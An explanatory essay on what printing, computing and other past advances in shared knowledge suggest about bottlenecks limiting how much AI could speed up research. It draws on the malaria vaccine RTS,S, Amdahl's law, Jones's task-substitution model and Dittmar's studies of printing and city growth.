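# What past leaps in shared knowledge and calculation show about the limits on faster research

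## The question and how history can answer it

Collective cognition is the joint capacity of many people and their tools to record, share, calculate and reason. Since the fifteenth century, a handful of inventions have made parts of it far cheaper or easier. Printing cut the cost of copying texts, cheap post and then the telegraph cut the cost of sending messages, and computers cut the cost of calculation. The internet made it easier to search other people's writing and to work with them at a distance. Artificial intelligence (AI) may now make reasoning cheaper too. If reasoning became very cheap, what would still take time? The earlier inventions offer some evidence, because historians can study how much research sped up after each one and what held it back where it sped up only a little.

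There is reason to expect leaps in shared knowledge and calculation to have large effects. Baily, Byrne and colleagues, in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (2026), distinguish ordinary innovations, whose effect on growth fades once everyone has them, from "inventions in the method of invention", which should raise growth for a long time because they make research more efficient by improving observation, analysis, communication or organisation. Printing, the telegraph, computers and the internet all look like candidates for the second kind.

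But none of them automated judgement. A printer could copy a wrong table of star positions as easily as a correct one, and people still had to decide which equations a computer should solve. The historical cases therefore show what happens when only some kinds of thinking become easier. This differs somewhat from the case that interests people now, in which judgement might be automated too.

### One invention from idea to use

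Some steps in research are cognitive, meaning that they consist of handling information, such as reading, calculating, designing or analysing. Others are non-cognitive and can't be completed by thinking alone, such as running an experiment, building a plant or obtaining approval. RTS,S, the first malaria vaccine approved for wide use, involved many steps of both kinds. The table draws mainly on Works in Progress' *Why we didn't get a malaria vaccine sooner* (2023), with some dates from the review *Malaria vaccines* and Zavala's *RTS,S* (2022). The latest figures come from a UNICEF statement in allAfrica's *Gavi and Unicef Secure Lower Malaria Vaccine Price* (2026).

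| Step | What happened with RTS,S | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | 1967: a US team finds that irradiated parasites protect mice. 37% of vaccinated mice develop malaria, against 90% of the others | Reasoning and experiment together |
| Design | Early 1980s to 1987: researchers identify a protein on the parasite's surface and build a vaccine around part of it | Mostly cognitive |
| Experiment | 1996 to 2015: trials in volunteers, then in African adults and children | Non-cognitive, apart from planning and analysis |
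| Construction | 2015: the manufacturer, GSK, puts production on hold. 2026: a new factory still needs approval from the World Health Organization (WHO) | Non-cognitive |
| Approval | 2015 to 2021: the European regulator is satisfied, but the WHO asks for pilot studies before endorsing wide use | Non-cognitive, apart from assessing the evidence |
| Adoption | 2024 onwards: malaria vaccination becomes routine, reaching 25 African countries by October 2026 | Mostly non-cognitive |

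RTS,S was created in 1987, and the WHO endorsed it 34 years later, in 2021. Trials and pilot studies took 23 of those years. If all the work between 1987 and the first field trial in 1998 had taken no time, the vaccine would have arrived 11 years sooner, and the whole process would have run about one and a half times as fast. Even this overstates how much time faster thinking could have saved, because those 11 years included laboratory work and experiments on volunteers.

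But a scientific insight might also have saved years of fieldwork in the trials. Researchers had no strong "correlate of protection", a signal in the blood that predicts who is immune. Without one, they could not generalise from a single trial, so they repeated the work in different regions and at different doses.

An earlier episode in the same history is a plainer case of delay for want of thought. Researchers found a rodent that carries malaria, the thicket rat, in 1948, but for 16 years laboratories abroad could not get the parasite through its whole life cycle. Then Meir Yoeli and Jerome Vanderberg went back to the original papers and noticed that the rats' forest was at 18 to 21°C, while other laboratories had been working at around 30°C. They lowered the temperature and the experiment worked. The clue had been in print all along. (Luck came into it too: Vanderberg later pointed out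 that a related parasite would have tolerated a much wider range of temperatures.)

*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) divides scientific work into eight steps, from synthesising the literature to communicating findings. Most can be done at a desk. Only one, "executing simulations and interacting with the physical world", clearly requires leaving it, but for RTS,S that step took most of the time. A failed experiment also sends researchers back to the design or the literature, so a slow step may be repeated several times.

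The mix of tasks in research varies a good deal by field. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, compares an economics project on US Census data with the design of a cancer drug. The economist needs approval to use the data and has to clear the results for disclosure, but the rest is largely reading, coding and statistics. The drug has to be tested in cells, animals and people, so faster reasoning should help the economist more than the drug designer.

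### Four suspected limits

The current vocabulary for this problem comes from *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei borrowed an idea that economists apply to labour, land and capital. An air force needs planes and pilots, for example, and hiring more pilots does little good once the planes run out. He proposed studying the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, by asking how much a little more intelligence helps with a given task and what runs short when intelligence is plentiful. Whatever runs short is a bottleneck, a step that limits how fast the whole process can go even when the other steps become much faster. In Jones's model, which is built around Amodei's phrase, a bottleneck parameter, θ, measures how poorly one research task can replace another. The further θ lies below zero, the more the weakest tasks limit progress.

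Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, had made the sceptical case sixteen years earlier in *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his site The Technium. He disputed the expectation that a machine smarter than people would solve most technical problems within days. He named the error "thinkism", which a later restatement, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, defines as the mistaken belief that greater intelligence alone can solve problems. Kelly argued that without experiments, prototypes and failures, an intelligence can have "thoughts but not results". In his view, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, and nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism.

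Kelly and Amodei disagree less than they seem to. Kelly accepted that a very intelligent machine would speed science up. Amodei uses almost the same particle-physics example, adding only that great intelligence might get a bigger accelerator built sooner. They disagree about how often intelligence can be used to get round an obstacle. Amodei points to CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system that is now a standard tool for editing genes. Biologists had known of it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize it could be used this way. He also expects constraints to loosen with time, for instance if researchers invent a laboratory test that replaces work on live animals. The disagreement is therefore partly about how many delays in past research resemble the thicket rats and how many resemble the vaccine trials, which is an empirical question.

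Amodei lists five limiting factors: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, intrinsic complexity, constraints from humans, and physical laws. For historical work, a slightly different division into four recurring limits is more useful, because records of money, permissions and organisations survive.

Experiments take time because living things, materials and machines change at their own pace, and because one result often determines what to try next. GSK's partners tested the malaria vaccine RTS,S in older children before younger ones, and in infants last, as a precaution against side effects. Even with more researchers, they could not have run these stages at the same time without giving up that precaution.

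**Capital** means the money, instruments and plant that research and production require. In 1999 GSK agreed to continue with RTS,S only if the researchers found outside funding. The US army had lost interest by then, and the money eventually came through a programme that the Gates Foundation supported. By 2015 the trials had cost more than $550 million, compared with $100–200 million for recent rotavirus vaccine trials.

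**Regulation** covers the approvals a working invention needs and the rules it must meet before it can be used. It is hard to separate from experiment, since regulators often ask for more evidence. The WHO wanted pilots to rule out a possible link between the vaccine and meningitis and to see whether the vaccine was safe in ordinary use. The pilots found no sign of harm, so the delay did produce information. But they took four years to set up, largely because researchers had to raise more money and hire new staff, so a shortage of capital prolonged the delay that the regulatory decision had started.

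**Coordination** is the work of getting many people and organisations to act together, and to reorganise when something new arrives. It can fail from too much agreement as well as too little. In 1955 the WHO launched a campaign to eradicate malaria on the premise that existing tools, chiefly the pesticide DDT, would be enough. Malaria scientists largely gave up research to manage spraying programmes, and research funding shrank, even though insects were already becoming resistant to DDT.

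### Explaining a disappointing result

To measure whether research sped up, one must choose an outcome, such as crop yield, chip density or survival from a disease. The rate of progress is the improvement in that outcome per year, and research productivity is that rate divided by the research effort devoted to it. For whole economies the usual measure is total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour, capital and land combined. Economists calculate its growth by subtracting the growth of the inputs, each weighted by its share of income, from the growth of output. If output grows by 3% in a year and the weighted inputs grow by 2%, total factor productivity has grown by about 1%.

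A productivity statistic calculated as a remainder includes errors in the data and the effects of better management as well as those of better technology, and it misses much that matters. A study in *The Lancet*, reported in allAfrica's *Five Years On, Africa Sees Results from Malaria Vaccine* (2026), found that the malaria vaccine RTS,S cut the risk of death by an eighth among children in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi. Very little of that benefit would appear in a productivity statistic.

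The American record looks disappointing by this measure. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, note that US spending on intellectual property products, a category that includes research, has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth in total factor productivity has been flat or falling. One possible explanation is that some physical or institutional limit has stalled research. Two competing explanations are that ideas have become harder to find, or that cognition has grown less than it seemed.

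If another step was the bottleneck, work should have piled up in front of it, such as designs without trial funding or products without a factory. Easing that step should speed up progress even if nobody does any more thinking. Fields that don't need the step should also gain more from the same technology. DeBardeleben points to mathematics, where a computer can hold the problem, the candidate solution and the decisive check. But the slow step may have been judgement, which printing and computers left to people. In that case, abundant AI reasoning would remove the bottleneck, and the historical record would understate what AI could do.

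Some argue that ideas have become harder to find because people find the easy ones first. If so, research productivity should fall even in fields with no new regulations and no lack of equipment, and the decline should begin before the technology arrives and continue after it. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) report falling research productivity across a wide range of industries, products and firms. Their best-known case is Moore's Law, the doubling of chip density every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

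Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, use 45 years of data on US firms' patents and reach a different conclusion. Patents per unit of research input have risen, but firms' growth has declined after allowing for the growth in their patents. That would mean the problem lies between having an idea and using it, and Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may be "harder to sell". The question remains open. Patent counts are a rough measure because they give a trivial patent the same weight as a great one, and *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists flawed measurement among the explanations not yet ruled out.

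The remaining possibility is that cognition grew less than the headline figures suggest. Ekerdt and Wu find that the share of the US labour force in research has tripled since the 1960s, but estimate that the average ability of researchers fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017, mainly because many more people went to college and the profession drew on a wider pool. Three times the share at half the ability is only about one and a half times the effort. They infer ability from earnings, partly from how much less people who leave research earn than those who stay, so the estimate depends on pay reflecting ability. Even if it is right, a halving of ability would explain only a factor of two, out of the factor of 18 to be explained in the chip case.

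Extra researchers also duplicate one another's work. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse cautiously estimate that a hundred times the research effort in one year would give a speed-up of only about thirty times. To test this explanation, a historian needs to know who used a new tool and for what, because counts of presses, computers or scientists are a poor measure of the thinking that people did.

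A single case can rarely decide between the explanations. Zavala attributes the slow development of the malaria vaccine RTS,S to biology. The parasite can reach the liver 10 to 15 minutes after a mosquito injects it, and antibodies no longer work after that, so a vaccine has to keep antibody levels high all the time. Works in Progress gives more weight to the lack of money and urgency for a disease of the poor, and the dates fit either explanation.

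### Why two kinds of evidence can disagree

Researchers usually isolate the effect of a historical event by comparing places or people whose conditions it changed with others whose conditions it didn't. An event that allows this comparison is called a natural experiment. If a telegraph line reached one town years before it reached a similar town nearby, the difference between the towns in those years gives an idea of what the telegraph did. A national growth record combines the effects of everything that happened and provides no similar case for comparison.

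A national growth record and a comparison of early and late adopters can give different results without either being wrong. If a country's growth would have slipped from 2% to 1% because ideas were getting harder to find, but a new technology added one percentage point, growth would stay at 2% and the technology would appear to have done nothing. Comparing early and late adopters would show the full one-point gain, because ideas were getting harder to find for both groups.

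Faster progress in a small field can also be too small to notice in national statistics. If a tool doubles the rate of progress in a field that supplies a hundredth of a country's productivity growth, growth of 1% becomes 1.01%. Benefits may also arrive too late to be counted because of the adoption lag, the time between an invention and its wide use. The malaria vaccine RTS,S dates from 1987, but the general rollout of malaria vaccines began in 2024. National statistics ending in 2020 would have included the cost of the research and almost none of the benefit.

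Natural experiments also have weaknesses. If inventors move from a town without a telegraph to a neighbouring town with one, the second town gains what the first loses, and comparing the two suggests a large effect even though the country as a whole has gained nothing. If the town without a telegraph learns from the connected town's discoveries, the gap narrows and the comparison understates the benefit. A good study therefore has to follow people as well as places, and check whether places without the technology still benefited from it indirectly.

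## How one slow step limits the gain from faster thinking

Suppose researchers need ten years for a project: four for reading, calculating and designing, and six for experiments and waiting. If the thinking took no time at all, they would still need six years, so the project would go about 1.7 times as fast. The general rule is Amdahl's law. If a share s of the time becomes instantaneous, the whole speeds up by

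1/(1 − s)

and if that share becomes k times faster instead, the whole speeds up by

1/(1 − s + s/k).

| Years of thinking in a ten-year project | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times faster | Speed-up if thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 9 | 5.3 | 10 |

When thinking takes two of the ten years, making it ten times faster captures nearly all of the possible gain. But when thinking takes nine years, going from ten times faster to instantaneous almost doubles the overall speed again.

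The law takes its name from Gene Amdahl, an engineer at IBM. Amdahl (1967) argued against building computers from many processors working side by side. He observed that about 40% of the instructions a computer executed were "housekeeping", the management of data, which seemed to have to happen in sequence. He thought a specialised machine might halve the housekeeping, but that cutting it to a third of its original size was highly improbable. Halving it would leave 20% of the original work and limit the speed-up to 5 times, while cutting it to a third would leave about 13% and raise the limit to 7.5 times. The paper contains no equations, but these figures fit his limit of "five to seven times".

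Amdahl also gave a reason why bottlenecks last: "If it were easy they would not have been left as bottlenecks." The same is probably true of research. People have had centuries to speed it up, so the steps that are still slow tend to be the hard ones. But Amdahl added that engineers had got past one such obstacle after another.

Twenty years later, *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) described three physics programs that a team at Sandia National Laboratories had run on 1,024 processors. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work was sequential, so Amdahl's formula would give a speed-up of roughly 110 to 200, but the team got 1,016 to 1,021. They had enlarged the problems to suit the machine, because people with more computing power usually choose a finer grid or more time steps instead of finishing the old calculation sooner. The sequential part, such as loading the program, hardly grew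 with the problem size.

Researchers might use faster thinking in the same way. A vaccine team could evaluate a hundred designs before a trial instead of one. The trial would take just as long, but it might test a much better vaccine. Amdahl's law limits how soon a given project can end, but it doesn't determine how good the result will be.

### Tasks that partly replace each other

Amdahl's law also assumes a fixed list of steps. In practice, some research tasks can partly replace others. For example, a chemist who can calculate which compounds will fail has fewer to test. Benjamin Jones allows for this by treating research as a large number of tasks and the rate of progress as an average of what researchers and machines get done on each. The bottleneck parameter, θ, determines the kind of average. He raises the output of each task to the power θ, takes the ordinary average of the results,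 and raises that average to the power 1/θ.

Suppose two tasks are equally important, and output on one rises from 1 to 100 while the other stays at 1. With θ = 1, the recipe gives the ordinary average, 50.5. As θ approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, 10. With θ = −1, the recipe gives the harmonic mean, 1.98, which is 1 divided by the average of 1 and 1/100 (0.505). Even if the improved task became infinitely productive, the harmonic mean would only reach 2. Jones (2026) put this as "Bottlenecks kill infinities" in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed. As θ falls further below −1, the result approaches 1, the output of the weaker task.

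Jones assumes θ is below zero, which means there is no progress if any one task isn't done at all. Amdahl's law is the case where θ = −1 and resources don't move between tasks, because a computer's overall speed is the harmonic mean of the speeds of its parts.

The formulas need four more quantities:

- x is the machine share of research spending. "Machines" here means everything except labour, including microscopes, materials and buildings as well as computers.
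- λ is the productivity multiple. If λ = 10, machines get ten times as much done for the same money.
- γ is the share of research tasks that machines already do.
- ρ is the share of today's human tasks that remain with humans after further automation.

If machines improve but take over no new tasks, the rate of progress rises by

[1 − x + x·λ^(−b)]^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1).

With θ = −1, the speed-up simplifies to 1/(1 − x + x/√λ)². In American and OECD statistics, labour makes up around two thirds of research spending, so Jones usually sets x at one third. As λ grows without limit, the last term vanishes and the speed-up approaches (3/2)², or 2.25. Machines a hundred times better (λ = 100) would already give 2.04.

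Even 2.25 is a high estimate of AI's effect, because much of the non-labour third pays for buildings, materials and instruments. Jones therefore works out a second case in which only half of the machine tasks improve without limit. In effect, x falls to one sixth, and the speed-up is (6/5)², or 1.44.

### Why moving the budget helps

Amdahl's law gives a speedup of 1.5 times if the same third of the time is eliminated, compared with 2.25 times in Jones's model. The model's figure is higher because Jones assumes that a laboratory divides a fixed budget so as to make the most progress. Once machine tasks cost nothing, spending on human tasks can rise from two thirds of the budget to all of it, which pays for 1.5 times as much human work. Removing the machine tasks' delay gives another factor of 1.5, and the two multiply to 2.25.

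The second factor applies only if money can speed up the remaining work. A laboratory can hire more technicians to prepare samples, but spending more won't make a child's immune system respond sooner. For a project held up by steps that money can't speed up, 1.5 is the better estimate.

The calculation also holds wages and machine prices fixed. That is reasonable for one laboratory, and perhaps for research as a whole, which Jones puts at about 3% of the economy. But if every laboratory tried to hire more people at once, some of the extra money would go into higher pay instead of more work.

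### Better machines and wider automation

The limits rise quickly once machines take over human tasks as well. The formula for both changes together is

[λ^(−b) · x · (1 − ρ(1 − γ))/γ + ρ(1 − x)]^(−1/b).

The part before the plus sign covers the tasks that machines do, including those they have newly taken over, and the part after it covers the tasks that people still do. As λ grows without limit, only the human part remains, so with θ = −1 and x = 1/3 the maximum speed-up is 2.25/ρ². The table uses Jones's assumption that machines do half of all research tasks at the start. The limits of 2.25, 4 and 225 are his own worked cases, and the other entries are calculated from his formula.

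| Share of human tasks that machines take over | Machines 10 times better | Machines 100 times better | Unlimited improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 14 | 59 | 225 |

Machines that are ten times better and do 90% of today's human tasks achieve more than infinitely good machines that do half of them. Improving a machine speeds up only the tasks it does, while automating more tasks reduces the human work that limits the overall pace. Jones finds that at θ = −1, a tenfold speed-up is impossible until machines take over roughly half of the human tasks, however good the machines are.

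The speed-up also depends on how good the machines are. In the same example, automating every task with machines no better than today's would give a speed-up of only 2.25 times. If machines were barely worth using on the tasks they already did, extending them to every other task would bring no gain.

Not all human tasks are cognitive, because people also do much of the laboratory work. Jones therefore expects a superintelligence to multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, but perhaps only modestly in drug development or particle physics. His model also leaves out the possibility that a thinker could shorten the list of tasks, as a blood test for immunity might have done for the malaria trials. Where such shortcuts are common, the model sets the limits on the gain from faster thinking too low.

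### How well anyone knows θ

The limits depend heavily on θ. If θ were −1/2 instead of −1, the limits of 2.25, 4 and 225 would become about 3.4, 8 and 3,375. If θ were −2, they would be about 1.8, 2.8 and 58.

The figure of −1 comes from a 2019 study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor. For each of hundreds of scientific and technological fields, they used a formula of the same form to relate results to the people who contributed, and found the best-fitting value of θ. It was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median field, which means that the weaker contributors matter more to the result than the stronger ones.

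Applying that number to machines is an assumption. Jones acknowledges in a footnote that the study varied people, not machines, and holds that the same principles apply. They may, but there are two reasons to doubt it. First, a good researcher and a mediocre one differ far less than a person and a computer do at arithmetic, and a curve that fits the small gap may not fit the large one. Second, people in a team can cover for one another in ways that a telescope and a statistician can't, which would make machines and people harder to interchange than colleagues are. On the other hand, scientists can redesign their work over a few decades around whatever has become easy, and a study of existing teams wouldn't capture that.

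Jones also argues, through a thought experiment, that θ must be low if doing one important task vastly better doesn't make progress explode. He estimates that a matrix his computer inverts in a minute would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy hasn't grown correspondingly faster. This is suggestive at best because, as he concedes in his 2026 talk, nobody has a good measure of understanding in economics.

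Jones proposes an experiment that could do better. It would take a research project already divided into separately graded tasks, vary how well some of them are done, and measure the effect on the whole project. One candidate is PaperBench, a test in which AI systems try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, with the work divided into 8,316 tasks. The experiment would give a value of θ for machines, but only for a field in which nearly all the work happens on a computer.

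### Bottlenecks between industries

Faster research in one industry may do little for the whole economy. In the 1960s the economist William Baumol noticed that industries with rapidly rising productivity tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while slow ones grow. This is usually called Baumol's cost disease. In his talk, Jones compares farming with restaurants. A combine harvester can bring in millions of pounds of corn in a day, so corn has become very cheap and people spend little of their money on it. A restaurant meal still needs cooks and waiters, much as it did fifty years ago, and people spend more on eating out than on computers.

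Suppose productivity rises by 20% a year in half of the economy and by 1% in the other half. Overall growth is 10.5%. But the products of the fast half become cheaper, and if people don't buy enough extra to make up for the lower prices, its share of spending falls. When that share reaches a tenth, overall growth is only 2.9%, although neither half has slowed down.

Jones describes a "double bottleneck" in which slow tasks hold back research in each industry, and slow industries hold back the economy. Charles Jones makes a similar point about "weak links" in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), and has also simulated them with Christopher Tonetti. He writes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive.

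This second layer matters less than it may appear to. Coey (2025) points out that AI could transform large parts of the economy and greatly raise living standards even if cost disease keeps overall growth slow. He thinks we should ask how much AI will raise productivity in each industry. The second layer also matters little for research with a narrower aim, such as improving survival from one cancer, which doesn't depend on how fast restaurants improve. A similar limit does apply to life expectancy, because a person cured of cancer can still die of heart disease.

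Even a small speed-up can have a large effect over time. At growth of 1.8% a year, living standards rise about fifteenfold in 150 years. Jones calculates that at 2.6% they would rise about fiftyfold. The higher growth rate is 1.44 times the lower one, the same speed-up as in his case where AI improves only half of the machine tasks.

### Partial and complete automation of invention

These multiples all apply to the moment when the machines improve. The gain fades if each discovery makes the next one harder. Aghion, Jones and Jones work out the long-run outcome in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), again assuming that no task can be skipped.

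They find a difference in kind between partial and complete automation. If machines take over some of the tasks of invention and then stop, technology ends up at a higher level, but growth goes back to its old rate. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, growth is faster but steady. Its long-run rate is

(growth in the number of researchers + growth in their effectiveness from automation)/(1 − φ)

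where φ, which is below 1, measures how far past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. Automation raises effectiveness because the same people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. If machines do every task, however, growth can accelerate without limit, and in the equations income becomes infinite within a finite time.

A richer society can build more machines but doesn't automatically have more people. As long as even a few essential tasks need humans, the number of people available for each of those tasks determines how fast research can go. Once machines can do every task, more output pays for more machine researchers, whose discoveries raise output again.

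Clancy's *What if we could automate invention?* gives an example in which each step up in technology takes twice as many years of inventors' work as the last. The number of inventors grows by 0.7% a year, doubling every century, so society climbs one step per century. If machines take over 2.3% of the remaining tasks every year, the labour available for each remaining task grows by 3% a year, doubling every 23 years, so society climbs one step every 23 years. After a century people do only a tenth of the original tasks, but the pace is the same as in the first year. If machines did everything, and each step allowed society to build ten times as many of them, a step of 100 years would be followed by steps of 20 years, 4 years and less than one year.

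The same example shows how a large initial speed-up can fade. Suppose machines took over 90% of the tasks overnight and no more after that. With ten times as many people on each remaining task, the next step would take about 14 years instead of 100. But the steps after it would take about 24, 39 and 56 years, gradually returning towards 100. Jones's initial speed-up of 225 is therefore compatible with the steady long-run growth that Aghion and colleagues find.

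Clancy thinks this long-run result fits the computer age. Word processors, statistical packages and search engines have taken over one research task after another, while growth has been steady or slowing. On this account, continuing automation may have kept growth from slowing more.

The contrast between partial and complete automation depends on every task being essential. Clancy writes that if scientists could make as many discoveries with far fewer experiments and far more data analysis, machines that could only analyse data would have nearly the same effect as machines that could do everything. Aghion and colleagues show that in the borderline case of θ = 0, growth can explode without complete automation if machines do a large enough share of the tasks.

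Complete automation might not produce an explosion either. Aghion and colleagues compare research to fishing in a pond, where AI may replace the fishermen without changing what is in the water. Natural laws also limit some essential processes. They leave power plants little room to become more efficient, for example, even though computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War.

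Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, quantify the fishing problem for an economy that automates research but still needs people to produce goods. Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimate that 1% more research effort eventually raises the level of technology by about a third of 1%. So if technology improves by 1%, output rises by 1% and pays for 1% more machine researchers. They raise technology by another third of 1%, which leads to a further ninth of 1%, and so on, for a total of 1.5%. Automating all research would therefore make long-run growth one and a half times as fast, after a period of faster growth while investment in machine researchers surged.

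Long-run growth is faster if research yields more than that. Ekerdt and Wu's estimate rises from a third to three fifths when they allow for the falling average ability of researchers, and the higher figure makes long-run growth two and a half times as fast. If the figure is above 1, each round of the loop is bigger than the one before and growth explodes. Trammell and Korinek put it at about 5 for computer chips, but this assumes that chip research has gained nothing from advances in other industries. Even then, growth would explode only if automated research needed nothing but chips.

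## Printing and the cost of copying knowledge

Until the mid-fifteenth century, scribes copied almost every book in Europe by hand. Around 1450 Johannes Gutenberg opened a workshop in the German city of Mainz that printed from movable metal type. A printer arranged separate letters into a page, printed as many copies as he wanted, and then reused the letters for another page.

### Cheaper books and more of them

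Book prices fell by two thirds between 1450 and 1500, according to the economic historian Jeremiah Dittmar's *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011). In a later draft paper, *The Economic Origins of Modern Science* (2019), Dittmar puts the labour of writing at two thirds of the cost of a manuscript. *Historic trends in book production*, by the research group AI Impacts, cites an estimate that printing cut the labour per copy by a factor of 341. That removed nearly all of the labour cost, but buyers still had to pay for the paper, so Amdahl's law would predict a fall in price of about two thirds. The match with the estimated fall is partly luck, since printers had new costs of their own and papermaking was improving too.

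Prices kept falling after 1500, but estimates of the decline differ. A Dutch series shows them halving again by 1800, but it infers prices from the cost of materials. Dittmar's 2019 paper instead uses more than 1,600 prices that buyers and booksellers recorded between 1460 and 1625. About half come from Christopher Columbus's son Hernando Colón, who noted what he paid for each book. Prices in the full dataset fell by 2.4% a year relative to wages, or about 1.7% after allowing for changes in format and content. At 2.4% a year, the price of a book relative to wages falls to about a thirtieth of its starting level in 140 years.

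Output also grew faster. In *Charting the "Rise of the West"*, Buringh and Van Zanden (2009) estimate that Western European book production grew by around 1% a year over thirteen centuries. AI Impacts split their series at 1500 and found that output doubled every 104 years before then and every 43 years afterward, equivalent to growth of 0.7% and 1.6% a year.

These figures are rough. Buringh and Van Zanden estimated the number of manuscripts by applying many corrections to the number that survive, and the number of printed books by multiplying the number of known titles by an assumed print run. They assumed a typical run grew from 100 copies in the 1450s to 500 in 1500. The British Library's catalogue lists 27,873 books printed before 1501, so runs of that size imply between 3 and 14 million copies. Few of these were scientific, and even in the late sixteenth century only about 3% of printed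 books were on scientific subjects.

### Identical copies

The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979) that printing also changed what scholars could do with books. Each scribe added mistakes to those already in the text, so a text tended to get worse with each copy. Two readers in different cities could never be sure they had the same diagram or the same number. Copies of a printed edition were nearly identical, so a reader could report an error on a particular page, the printer could correct it in the next edition, and the text could improve over time. Because books were cheap, a scholar could also put several authorities side by side instead of travelling from one library to another.

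Eisenstein's examples include the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe. In 1563, aged sixteen, Tycho checked printed tables of planetary positions against an observed close approach of Jupiter and Saturn. The tables based on the older astronomy were about a month out, and those based on Copernicus were several days out. Finding the errors took little time once he had both sets of tables. Correcting them took about two decades of observation with instruments he had specially built, then years of calculation by Johannes Kepler, who published his own tables in 1627.

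Print also established who had discovered something first. In 1610 Galileo hurried his telescope observations into print because he was afraid someone else would publish first.

Early printed books were less reliable than Eisenstein's account may suggest. A witness told the Venetian authorities in 1496 that printers were stealing proofs from their rivals' pressmen to publish the same book first. In *The Nature of the Book* (1998), the historian Adrian Johns argued that readers had good reason to distrust print, and that printers, booksellers and learned societies had to build up its reliability over generations. If so, the ability to compare and correct texts would have grown more slowly than the number of books.

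### Printing and the growth of cities

Dittmar's 2011 study tested whether printing had any economic effect by comparing 205 cities that had a press by 1500 with cities that had none. It measured growth by population because income records are missing for most cities. The printing cities had grown no faster than the others in the fifteenth century, but the study's main estimate is that they grew 60% faster than similar cities between 1500 and 1600.

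This comparison would be misleading if printers had chosen places that were about to prosper. Dittmar addressed this problem using the secrecy of the early trade. Casting type required a precise alloy of lead, tin and antimony, and in the 1450s only a few men in Mainz knew how to do it. Nearly all early printers were Germans who had learned from Gutenberg's circle or its former apprentices. Travel was expensive, and a printer who had found a good town had little reason to leave. Cities near Mainz were therefore more likely to get a press early, for reasons that had little to do with their prospects.

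Dittmar first used each city's distance from Mainz to predict how likely it was to have a press, after allowing for the city's other features. He then tested whether cities with a higher predicted chance grew faster. Economists call distance an "instrument" in this calculation, and it is valid only if distance from Mainz affected growth through printing alone. Dittmar found no clear link between distance from Mainz and growth before 1500, or between distance and having a university. He also repeated the calculation with distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and none of them gave a significant result.

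The table converts his estimates into the size a printing city would have reached by 1600, relative to a similar city without a press that started at the same size.

| Comparison | Relative size in 1600 |
|---|---|
| Allowing for size, location and institutions | 1.2 times |
| Cities with population figures for every century from 1300 | 1.4 times |
| Using distance from Mainz | 1.8 times |
| Seaports only | 4.0 times |
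| Cities that were not seaports | 1.1 times (may be chance) |

The Mainz estimate is the least affected by printers' choices of where to work, but it is imprecise. Its standard error gives a 95% range from almost no effect to a city three times as large. Demand for books also influenced where printers went. *Tradition Meets Innovation* (Wegmueller and Sussman, 2025) finds that in the Holy Roman Empire, cities with many monasteries adopted printing at more than twice the rate of cities with few. This makes the simple comparisons less trustworthy. The Mainz estimate would be less trustworthy too if places near Mainz had more monasteries and those monasteries helped cities grow in other ways.

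The advantage of ports suggests that printing helped by giving merchants books they could use. Ports were slightly less likely than other cities to have a press, and the fourfold figure is rough because it depends on only 16 ports that had one. The first known printed mathematics book, the *Treviso Arithmetic* of 1478, was for young men going into trade. Hundreds of manuals on currency conversion, interest and bookkeeping followed.

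Printing probably did less to spread industrial techniques, which Dittmar says still depended heavily on the movement of skilled workers. For example, the first known printed instructions for casting type appeared in 1540, about ninety years after Gutenberg's invention.

### From city growth to science

City growth is a poor measure of research because it doesn't track discoveries, or even income per person. More people died in cities than were born there, so cities grew mainly by attracting migrants. Dittmar calculates that printing accounted for between 18% and 68% of European city growth in the sixteenth century, but this assumes that cities with printing did not grow at the expense of other cities.

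His 2019 paper looks at science more directly, by counting the inventions and discoveries listed in a German handbook from 1908. It finds few between 1200 and 1450, with no growth, and then a steady rise. The payrolls of Italian universities show a similar change. Before printing, the median professor earned about as much as a skilled craftsman. By the second quarter of the sixteenth century, he earned twice as much. Professors of scientific subjects gained about 25% more than their colleagues, although before printing the trend had favoured classical languages, poetry and rhetoric.

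This evidence has two weaknesses. First, printing helped preserve records of discoveries, so the handbook may list few early ones partly because nobody remembered them. The payrolls don't have this problem. Second, the important university cities all got presses at about the same time, so there is no similar university without printing to compare them with. The timing still suggests that printing had an effect, because pay shifted towards science before both Columbus's voyage and the Reformation. Printing probably increased scientific activity within a generation or two, but nobody has measured by how much.

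### A century of printing without growth in England

National figures look different. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates that total factor productivity in England did not grow between 1250 and 1600. It then grew by about 2% per decade until 1800, and by 5% per decade between 1810 and 1860. England got its first press in 1476, more than a century before productivity began to rise.

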